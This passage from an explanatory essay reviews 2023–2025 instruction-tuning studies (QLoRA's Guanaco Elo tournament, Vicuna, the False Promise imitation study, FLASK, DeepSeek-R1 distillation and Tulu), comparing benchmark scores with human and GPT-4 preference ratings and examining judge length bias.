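Dettmers and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to compare answers to the Vicuna questions. The answers came from eight systems, including the four Guanaco models, which the team had trained on OASST1. According to the model card, *Guanaco Models Based on LLaMA*, the workers saw each pair of answers in random order, while GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders.

The team turned these judgments into Elo ratings, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) had adopted for chatbots a few weeks earlier. If system A has rating R_A and system B has rating R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

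E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Every system starts at 1,000. After each match, A's rating changes by 32 × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E_A is A's expected score, so an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result. The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, so the team averaged them over 10,000 random orders.

Based on the crowdworkers' votes, Guanaco 65B had a rating of 1023 and GPT-4 had a rating of 1176. The difference is 153 points, and 10^(153/400) is about 2.41, so Guanaco's expected share of wins against GPT-4 is 1/(1 + 2.41), or 29%. A win would raise Guanaco's rating by about 23 points, and a loss would lower it by about 9.

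| System | Elo from people (rank) | Elo from GPT-4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

As a judge, GPT-4 rated its own answers much higher than people did. By its ratings, Guanaco 65B would beat GPT-4 only 13% of the time.

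The largest disagreement is over Guanaco 7B, which people ranked third of the eight systems and GPT-4 ranked last. The crowdworkers' ratings imply that it would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, and GPT-4's ratings imply 38%. Dettmers and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between the two rankings (the ranks they print give 0.62). Without Guanaco 7B, the rankings would differ only in the order of Guanaco 13B and ChatGPT. It's hard to know whether the disagreement over Guanaco 7B or the close agreement on the other seven systems is more typical.

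Agreement on individual answers was weaker. The Fleiss kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority vote of the human judges. Even among the crowdworkers, it was only 0.42. When Dettmers and colleagues compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B themselves, they often disagreed about which was better. Noisy votes tend to pull Elo ratings together, which may be one reason the human ratings cover a narrower range than GPT-4's.

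The tournament included no model trained on FLAN v2, so the paper's evidence that FLAN v2 produces unpopular answers comes entirely from GPT-4, even though the paper also has human ratings. People would probably have agreed with GPT-4, though this is an inference from other models and other judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and OpenAI's labelers had already marked down a FLAN-trained GPT-3 in 2022.

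The tournament provides a different kind of human evidence that the two measurements diverged. Guanaco 7B scores 36.6 on MMLU and Guanaco 65B scores 62.2, but the larger model's Elo rating from people is only 13 points higher, which corresponds to winning 52% of the time. People also preferred Guanaco 7B to ChatGPT, whose underlying model, GPT-3.5, scores 70.0 on MMLU in the table by Zheng and colleagues. The exact order of the Guanaco models means little, because the tournament used 80 questions and the judges often disagreed, but a difference of more than 25 points on MMLU had almost no visible effect on what these people chose.

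Guanaco's answers could be confidently wrong. Asked to factorize 1833, the 65B model cheerfully agreed to help, called it a prime number, and then listed factors that multiply to 306. Even careful readers can miss a wrong number in a fluent sentence. The paper points out that the answer is wrong twice, but its own correction is also wrong. It gives the factors as 3, 17 and 43, which multiply to 2,193, when the correct factors are 3, 13 and 47.

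### Vicuna with more and less conversation

While QLoRA compared different kinds of data, Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of ShareGPT conversation used to train Vicuna. They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, their own set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 graded each of the 160 answers out of ten without seeing a rival answer, so there was no order of presentation to bias the grade.

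They made three training sets from 125,000 cleaned conversations. "All" contains every conversation, and "single" contains only the first exchange of each. They made "selected" by sorting the conversations with at least three replies by GPT-4 into 3,000 clusters and keeping the most central conversation from each cluster.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
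| Alpaca 7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna 7B, selected | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B, single | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna 7B, all | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, all | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality set of conversations quickly teaches a model the style that GPT-4 prefers, but doesn't improve its MMLU score much. They also conclude that training on ShareGPT consistently raises MMLU scores, and that more data raises them further. They recommend using both kinds of test. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* added MT-Bench and MMLU scores to its ratings from public votes.

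The table supports both conclusions. The 3,000 selected conversations produced 98% of the full dataset's MT-Bench gain but only 18% of its MMLU gain. Multiplying the training data by nearly 80 then added almost ten points on MMLU and 0.05 on MT-Bench.

The selected set and Alpaca contain about the same number of tokens. Training on Alpaca's 52,000 short exchanges raised the MMLU score more than twice as much as training on the selected set's 3,000 long conversations, but the selected set raised the MT-Bench score almost twice as much as Alpaca. With a small training budget, there seems to have been a trade-off between the two scores.

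The comparison with the selected set does not isolate the effect of size, however. GPT-4 wrote the set's replies and also graded the models trained on them, so the grades may partly reflect how well a model had learned to sound like GPT-4. The team also made five passes over this set, compared with three over the others. Nobody collected human ratings for the three 7B versions, so the evidence supports conclusions only about "the style that GPT-4 prefers," not about what people prefer.

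The full-dataset results are the strongest evidence against the idea that chat data and templated data have opposite effects. Training on all the conversations raised MMLU by 11.9 points at 7B and 5.1 at 13B, compared with 9.4 and 4.5 for FLAN v2 in the QLoRA experiments. The two teams' tests seem comparable, since they measured nearly identical scores for the untuned models. However, Zheng and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while the QLoRA team trained only a small set of added weights, which might account for some of Vicuna's advantage. Still, with enough conversations, a chat-trained model at least matched the FLAN v2 model on MMLU, where FLAN v2 had outperformed the seven other datasets.

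## The False Promise study, 2023: models that imitate ChatGPT

In the same month as the QLoRA paper, a group at Berkeley also trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations. Crowdworkers liked the resulting models, but their benchmark scores barely moved. The group's paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), argued that this happened because the models had learned ChatGPT's style without its accuracy and the raters had missed the errors.

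The study examined imitation models, which are open models fine-tuned on the outputs of a proprietary one. Many people in the technology industry then expected such models to eliminate the advantage of companies like OpenAI, encouraged by claims such as that Vicuna had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The researchers were partly criticizing their own work, since seven of the eight had released Koala, another imitation model, in April 2023.

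### Broad and targeted imitation

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish two goals. Broad imitation tries to reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour on everything, while targeted imitation copies it on a single task.

For broad imitation, the team pooled about 50,000 cleaned ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests were varied. On average, a request and its closest match elsewhere in the data had a similarity of only 8% by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 61% in a SuperNI sample of about the same size. The team trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and OpenAI's older GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this mixture. Each model saw its data once.

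The first targeted dataset imitated Natural Questions. The team took ten question-and-answer pairs from that benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar pairs with answers of a few words. This produced 6,000 examples. The team later added a second targeted dataset, for which ChatGPT summarized 200,000 passages from a collection of Reddit posts.

### High ratings and flat benchmarks

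The final version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024) reports that 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model to 255 prompts. The answers were unlabeled and in random order. Workers chose the better one "according to overall subjective quality" or called the two equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team had removed coding and non-English prompts because crowdworkers couldn't reliably review them, along with any prompt that closely resembled the training data.

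Raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This share levelled off quickly as the training data grew, but it rose with the size of the base model.

GPT-4 judged the same prompts and showed the same two trends, but it gave the imitation models a lower share than human raters did. In the paper's chart, the 13B model's share is below half, which differs from the human figure by more than the paper's phrase "slightly larger absolute preference" for ChatGPT suggests. Answer order may explain some of the difference, because the paper describes shuffling the answers for people but mentions no such step for GPT-4, whose verdicts often changed with the order in other studies.

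Increasing the amount of broad imitation data did little to improve scores on MMLU, HumanEval, Natural Questions and GSM8K, and some scores fell below the base model's. Larger base models did better on all four. The team reported exact scores for Natural Questions and for summaries of CNN news stories. They scored the summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with a reference summary.

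| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | CNN summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

At 13B, broad imitation lowered the Natural Questions score from 20 to 15. Targeted imitation raised it to 27, which closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT with only 6,000 short examples. So few examples can't have contained many of the answers in the test. They did give the model practice with its form, and one of the ten seed questions, about a song from the film *High Society*, also appears as a solved example in the test prompt. Some of the gain, and some of the broad model's loss, may therefore reflect answer format more than knowledge. (The caption to these scores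 calls the test zero-shot, but the printed prompt contains three solved examples.)

The summarization scores, added in the 2024 version, fit the paper's argument less well. Broad imitation improved them at both model sizes, and at 7B it did almost as well as targeted imitation. Yet according to the text, the broad models did not improve on any benchmark the team measured. According to the caption, summaries improved "only slightly", which understates a rise from 22.1 to 28.7. However, a model can raise its ROUGE score by learning what a summary looks like, so the result isn't strong evidence of a new ability.

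The conclusion also became milder. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". A year later, they wrote that imitation was useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output but fell short of its promise in many ways. In both versions, they recommended building better base models over collecting more imitation data.

### The style measurements

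The team compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's to find out what the models had learned. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second answer it gave to the same prompt, as a rough upper limit on how closely a model could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
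| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The model's tone had reached ChatGPT's level by 20 million tokens, and after 150 million it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. It also learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does, which made its output less toxic, so the "style" it learned included some behaviour that users and companies care about.

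The paper illustrates the problem with a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that adjusts a program's choices according to the rewards that follow them. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT's answer has an overview, three differences and a summary, and it is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with four differences. One of them is that standard REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", which is false because REINFORCE has no critic.

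The researchers call this answer completely inaccurate, which is a little harsh because its first sentence describes actor-critic methods fairly well. But the list of differences is the part that answers the question, and a reader new to the subject would have little reason to doubt it.

### Were the raters misled?

Gudibande and colleagues argue that the imitation models matched ChatGPT in style but not in accuracy, and that raters still scored them about the same as ChatGPT. They infer that the raters responded to confident, well-organized writing and overlooked the mistakes. This explanation is plausible, and there is other evidence that raters miss errors, but the study's own experiments don't establish it.

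One problem is that the raters judged answers to different prompts from those in the benchmarks. A model that is poor at trivia can still write a good cover letter, and a rater who likes the letter hasn't made a mistake. The clearest case is code, where ChatGPT scored far higher than the imitation models on HumanEval. The raters saw no coding prompts, so even perfect raters could not have noticed the imitation models' weakness at coding.

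No one scored the factual accuracy of the answers the raters saw. A direct test would be to mark the errors in all 255 pairs and count how often people preferred the less accurate answer. Without that test, the claim that these raters missed errors rests on benchmark scores from other questions and on the actor-critic example. The paper doesn't report how raters judged that pair.

The 70% figure also counts ties. It implies that ChatGPT's answer won on about 30% of prompts, but the paper doesn't divide the rest into wins and ties. If 40% were ties, the two models won equally often. If 60% were ties, ChatGPT won three times as often as the imitation model, and the raters had seen a substantial difference after all. (With three raters and three options, some pairs could also have split one vote each way, and the paper doesn't explain how the team counted those.)

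Some of the study's own results suggest that raters responded to more than style. Ratings rose with the size of the base model, as benchmark scores did, although all three base models had learned from the same kind of ChatGPT answers. This isn't decisive, because a larger model might also be better at imitating ChatGPT's style. The results for different amounts of data are ambiguous too. Between 20 and 150 million tokens, the model's use of lists became much more like ChatGPT's but its ratings barely changed, so lists apparently didn't affect ratings much. Tone might have, since its similarity to ChatGPT's levelled off early, but the models had probably also learned early on to answer the question, which would also raise ratings.

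### FLASK scores each skill separately

Two months later, *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provided part of the missing test by having judges score the same answers for both style and correctness. About two-fifths of its 1,740 tasks came from the Self-Instruct, Koala, Vicuna and WizardLM test sets, and most of the rest came from academic datasets. For each task, GPT-4 picked the three most relevant of twelve skills. A judge then scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each of those skills, using a written scale and a reference answer.

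These are some of the average scores that GPT-4 gave to Vicuna 13B and to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT:

| Skill | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 2.26 | 3.94 | 1.68 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.85 | 4.26 | 1.41 |
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 3.77 | 1.20 |
| Common sense | 3.48 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Comprehension | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.44 |
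| Readability | 4.65 | 4.86 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.56 | 0.20 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the False Promise study, and they broadly do, but by their measure imitation models lagged mainly in reasoning. Vicuna came close to GPT-3.5 in readability and conciseness and fell well short in logic. Its gap in factuality, the weakness the False Promise study emphasizes, was only slightly larger than its gap in comprehension.

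The small gap in readability is weaker evidence than it appears. Both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. Human raters also barely agreed about readability. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.09, compared with 0.73 for logical correctness.

Ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, also rated four models' answers to 200 of the tasks. They too found that Vicuna and Alpaca trailed GPT-3.5 most in logic and background knowledge. So human raters can see the gap when they have a reference answer and are asked about correctness, neither of which was true of the Mechanical Turk workers.

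Two side experiments suggest that judges without that help miss errors, although both tested only model judges. When Ye and colleagues removed the reference answer from GPT-4's instructions, the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores fell from 0.68 to 0.52. When they replaced GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude, much of Vicuna's shortfall in logic and factuality disappeared, although the human ratings showed that shortfall. They suspect that Claude was too weak in those areas to recognize the errors.

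FLASK is a fairly independent check because it comes from a different university and tests different models, though its authors thank Wallace for feedback. Its main weakness is that it relies on GPT-4, which chose the skills, gave most of the scores, and wrote the reference answers for tasks that lacked them.

The same study helps explain why models trained on templated data got such poor ratings. Ye and colleagues compared LLaMA 13B models trained on different datasets, and the FLAN v2 model scored below the others on most skills. But it did about as well as the rest on tasks whose reference answer was under five words. They attribute its low scores to a failure to write long answers rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4 was again the judge, but here it was given a reference answer.

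### How flat were the benchmarks?

Other groups did get benchmark gains from ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna gained on MMLU at both 7B and 13B. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT, its GSM8K score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, where the Berkeley team had found little change.

The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. Vicuna's full run processed about seven times as much text as the largest False Promise run. FLASK offers some support for this. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on ShareGPT for several passes, the model acquired most skills in the first pass, but logical correctness and factuality kept improving afterwards, while readability declined. A single pass, as in the False Promise study, might teach most of the style but only some of the rest. Training volume can't explain all of the disagreement, however, because training on even Vicuna's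 small selected set of conversations slightly raised MMLU scores.

Wang and colleagues replied to the False Promise paper. They agree that models trained on the existing datasets remain well behind the best proprietary ones. But the models' scores varied so much between datasets that they expect significant gains from imitation data if it covers a wide range of skills. For instance, training LLaMA 13B on coding exercises answered by an OpenAI model raised its HumanEval pass@10 from 28.6 to 34.2.

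The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. The Berkeley researchers had already found that imitation works on tasks that are well represented in the training data, and Wang and colleagues in effect propose to represent more tasks. Collecting varied requests doesn't guarantee that the data will cover more tasks. The Berkeley team sorted 50 ShareGPT requests by hand, and the largest group asked for open-ended writing, while the researchers list no category for mathematics. Wang and colleagues also saw scores fall where the data had little relevant material. Training on ShareGPT, which is mostly in English, cut LLaMA 13B's score on the multilingual TyDi QA from 43.2 to 30.5.

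Neither group found that chat data improves everything. But by the end of 2023 there was substantial evidence against the stronger claim that imitating a better model adds almost nothing to benchmark scores, and that evidence soon became much stronger.

### Distilled reasoning models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples of R1's output. It used only supervised training for these models, so the method was essentially the same as in the False Promise study, except that DeepSeek owned the model it was copying.

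The company tested the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for US high-school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The scores are percentages correct on a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
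| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The table has no scores for the same models before distillation. The closest comparison in the paper is an earlier 7B Qwen model tuned for mathematics, which scored 7.9% on AIME 2024. The newer base model might account for some of the 48-point difference, but surely not most of it. DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from R1. It scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

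These results contradict the heading of Gudibande and colleagues' analysis, "Imitation models learn style, not content", because what the distilled models learned from R1 enabled them to solve problems.

They fit much better with the paper's distinction between targeted and broad imitation. DeepSeek reports the distilled models' scores only on mathematics, science and programming, the kinds of problem R1 was built to solve. Even there, the transfer was uneven. The smallest model beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but trailed it by 16 on each of the other two tests. The base model mattered too, as the Berkeley team had argued. With the same training data, the Qwen 7B model scored 27 points higher on AIME than the 1.5B one. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, both started from versions of Qwen already specialized in mathematics.

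The data also differed from ChatGPT conversations in ways that the 2023 experiments never tested. It was probably much larger. At an average of only 1,000 tokens per sample, it would total 800 million tokens, more than five times the largest False Promise dataset. It also contained worked reasoning, which can be far longer than a finished answer. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711 tokens. A model that copies ChatGPT's finished answers learns what a good answer looks like, while one that copies R1's reasoning also learns to try an approach, check it and start again. That might count as a style of writing, but it makes the final answer more likely to be right, so the line between style and content is less clear than the 2023 paper assumed.

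Later work raised the scores further by training the distilled models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In the survey's results, this raised the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 43.1% (DeepScaleR) and the 7B model's from 55.5% to 69.8% (Skywork-OR1-Math).

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, was the opposite of the False Promise models, with strong benchmark results and poor ratings. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and a fixed output format. It scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, about twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the test that adjusts for answer length, R1-Zero's win rate was 24.7% and V3's was 70.0%. R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek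 added conversational examples and training on preferences, among other changes. R1 scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and its win rate was 87.6%.

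## Tulu, June 2023: twelve datasets on one base model

The QLoRA study compared eight datasets on a single benchmark, and the False Promise study used several benchmarks but mostly one kind of data. In June 2023, Wang and colleagues combined the two designs by tuning LLaMA 13B on twelve datasets, one at a time, and testing each model on five benchmarks and AlpacaEval. This let them check whether templated data and chat data had opposite effects. The AlpacaEval win rates differed as much as that would imply, but the benchmark scores mostly didn't.

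### One recipe for every dataset

The team converted all twelve datasets to the same chat format, with one marker before each user message and another before each reply, so differences in layout can't explain the results. They trained each model for two passes over its data, updating all of its weights. The datasets ranged from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples. The full FLAN v2 is far larger, so the team used a sample of 100,000.

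CoT contains old NLP tasks from the FLAN v2 collection, with the reasoning written out before each answer. It was also cut to 100,000 examples. Databricks employees wrote Dolly. Baize contains conversations that ChatGPT generated by talking to itself, and Code-Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's requests but replaces the answers with GPT-4's. The other seven datasets are SuperNI, FLAN v2, OASST1, Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, Alpaca and ShareGPT.

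The team also made two mixtures. The "human" mixture combines FLAN v2, CoT, Dolly and OASST1. The "human+GPT" mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. The team named the LLaMA models trained on this second mixture Tulu.

The main results use zero-shot MMLU; GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard with worked reasoning in the prompt; TyDi QA with the relevant passage supplied; and pass@10 on HumanEval. To save time, the team ran only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so a typical score has a standard error of about three points. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each answer with Davinci-003's, with the two shown in random order. The untuned LLaMA has no win rate because it barely follows instructions without special prompting.

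These are the scores from the paper's revised version for the untuned model, six of the datasets and the two mixtures:

| Data used to tune LLaMA 13B | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | HumanEval | Benchmark mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 4.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
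| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 56.5 |

The benchmark mean is the plain average of the five benchmark scores. It isn't in the paper, whose own "average" column counts the win rate as a sixth score. ShareGPT leads FLAN v2 by 12 points in that column, but by only 1.2 without the win rate.

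### Testing the mirror image

The win rates fit the usual summary, with the three templated datasets (SuperNI, CoT and FLAN v2) averaging 4.5% and the three chat datasets in the table averaging 63.9%.

Templated data had no corresponding lead on the benchmarks. The benchmark mean averaged 33.0 for the three templated datasets and 33.8 for the three chat datasets, both within a point of the untuned LLaMA's 33.6.

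The summary has some basis, since a templated dataset had the highest score of the twelve on four of the five benchmarks: FLAN v2 on MMLU, CoT on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and SuperNI on TyDi QA. But the same datasets did badly on other benchmarks. Training on SuperNI gave by far the worst score on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model's score fell from 39.3 to 4.5. A drop that large probably has more to do with how the model answered than with what it could work out. All three templated datasets lowered the HumanEval score, while all three chat datasets raised it.

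CoT, apparently the strongest case for templated data, raised the benchmark mean six points above the untuned model's, but most of that gain came from GSM8K. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up paper on a second generation of Tulu models, mentions that the CoT data includes GSM8K's training problems, so the model had been trained on the same kind of question. Without GSM8K, the mean is 39.4 for CoT, 38.9 for FLAN v2, 38.6 for ShareGPT and 38.4 for the untuned model.

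ShareGPT's small lead over FLAN v2 doesn't deserve much weight either. In the June version, FLAN v2 had the higher benchmark mean, 34.9 to 33.4. The revised version puts ShareGPT ahead, almost entirely because its GSM8K score, measured on 200 questions, changed from 16.0 to 27.0. The appendix also reports a second setting for every benchmark, such as five-shot MMLU or GSM8K without written-out reasoning. Averaged over both settings, FLAN v2 gets 29.2, the untuned model 28.6 and ShareGPT 28.1. So the two datasets roughly tied on benchmarks, while their win rates differed by 67 points.

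The QLoRA study's main comparison, between FLAN v2 and OASST1, had the same outcome here. FLAN v2 beat OASST1 by 7.3 points on MMLU (5.0 in the QLoRA experiments at this model size) but lost on win rate, 3.2% to 58.1%. Yet FLAN v2's lead in the benchmark mean was only 2.4 points, because OASST1 did much better on HumanEval. QLoRA compared datasets only on MMLU, the benchmark on which FLAN v2 beat all eleven other datasets. If the QLoRA team had used HumanEval instead, they might not have found that benchmark score and win rate ranked the two datasets in opposite orders.

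A different choice of tests could even have made chat data such as ShareGPT the clear winner. The revised paper adds two safety tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen tries to draw out hateful text about particular groups. On TruthfulQA, 26.2% of the untuned model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 33.4% for FLAN v2 and 60.0% for ShareGPT. Both tuned models gave informative answers 91.2% of the time, so ShareGPT's higher score didn't come from dodging questions. On ToxiGen, the share of toxic outputs fell from 82.6% to 61.4% with FLAN v2 and to 2.5% with ShareGPT. Both tests are automatic and use fixed prompts, like other benchmarks. However, trained classifiers score them instead of answer keys, so the results may be more sensitive to style than those on the other five tests.

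### How the win rate tracks each score

The paper doesn't report the correlations below, but they can be calculated from its published scores for all twelve datasets. Each is a Pearson correlation with the AlpacaEval win rate, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 means they lie on a falling one.

| Compared with the win rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TyDi QA | −0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.18 |
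| MMLU | 0.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.38 |
| HumanEval | 0.72 |
| Mean of these five benchmarks | 0.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.92 |
| Average length of the responses in the training data | 0.91 |

The benchmark mean and the win rate are almost unrelated. Their correlation is 0.28, which with only twelve datasets is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.73. It falls to −0.04 without SuperNI and Self-Instruct, which did badly on both measures. The correlation between MMLU and the win rate similarly falls from 0.21 to −0.01 without Self-Instruct.

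A mirror image would need a strong negative correlation, and only TyDi QA has one. Its scores seem to have fallen after chat tuning partly because chat data contains little text in languages other than English and trains models to give longer answers than the scoring rule rewards. HumanEval has a positive correlation that is about as strong. The two largely cancel out in the benchmark mean, so the mean's correlation is near zero.

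As the last row of the table shows, the average length of the responses in a model's training data was a better predictor of how often GPT-4 would prefer the model's answers than its score on any of the five benchmarks.

### Unique tokens and a judge that only counts

Wang and colleagues also counted the unique tokens in each response and averaged the counts for each 13B model. The correlation between this average and the win rate was 0.96.

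They then built a dummy judge that picks whichever of two answers has more unique tokens, regardless of whether either is true or relevant. In a linear fit, the dummy's win rates account for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's (R² = 0.91). The dummy generally gave models higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but ranked them in much the same order.

Wang and colleagues don't believe that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, given how well it does on other tasks, though they call the count "a key preference". That seems about right. Both results compare averages for whole models, so they don't measure how often the two judges agreed on individual pairs of answers. If GPT-4 and the dummy both give a model a 60% win rate, they could still disagree on as many as 80% of the prompts.

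The pattern can also arise because longer answers are sometimes better. The AlpacaEval prompts include many requests for letters, plans and explanations, and a model trained on FLAN v2 tends to answer those with a phrase. A reader who asked for a cover letter and got six words would also prefer the longer answer, and the dummy judge would pick the same one only because of its length. Separating length from quality would require varying one while holding the other fixed.

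Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come close to a controlled test because they have the same 52,002 requests. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's responses, which average 65 tokens, and GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's, which average 162. Switching from Alpaca to GPT4-Alpaca raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1% and the benchmark mean from 30.4 to 32.5. Because the requests are the same, the responses can explain most of the difference in win rates. But GPT-4's responses were longer, probably better, and written by the same model that did the judging, so this comparison can't separate those effects.

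The last of these doesn't fully explain the win rates, because volunteers wrote OASST1 and the model trained on it still won 58.1% of its comparisons. People also wrote Dolly's responses, but those are less than half as long, and the Dolly model won 13.7%. Length isn't a full explanation either. CoT and Baize responses both average about 53 tokens, yet Baize's win rate was 21.9% and CoT's was 6.0%. Among stronger models, the one with shorter answers can have the higher win rate. In the AlpacaEval results that Ivison and colleagues list, an early version of GPT-3.5 wrote answers about a third shorter than the second-generation Tulu 7B's and had a win rate of 83.6%, against 73.9% for Tulu.

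A model's win rate also depends on the answers it is compared against. In September 2023 the Tulu team replaced Davinci-003's answers with longer ones, according to the changelog in the Allen Institute for AI's *Welcome to Open Instruct*. After the change, Alpaca's win rate at 13B fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, while OASST1's rose from 53.5% to 58.1%. The team switched to the official AlpacaEval software at the same time, so the longer answers may not be the only cause, but the models whose win rates fell were those with short answers. Later work, such as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), corrected win rates for length directly.

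### What people preferred

The human study used 332 prompts to compare Tulu 65B with ChatGPT, Tulu 7B, and a 65B LLaMA tuned on the human mixture. The paper shows the results only as charts, but the lead author's dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), gives the numbers. The last column below gives the percentages of prompts on which raters preferred the model in that row, called a tie, or preferred Tulu 65B.

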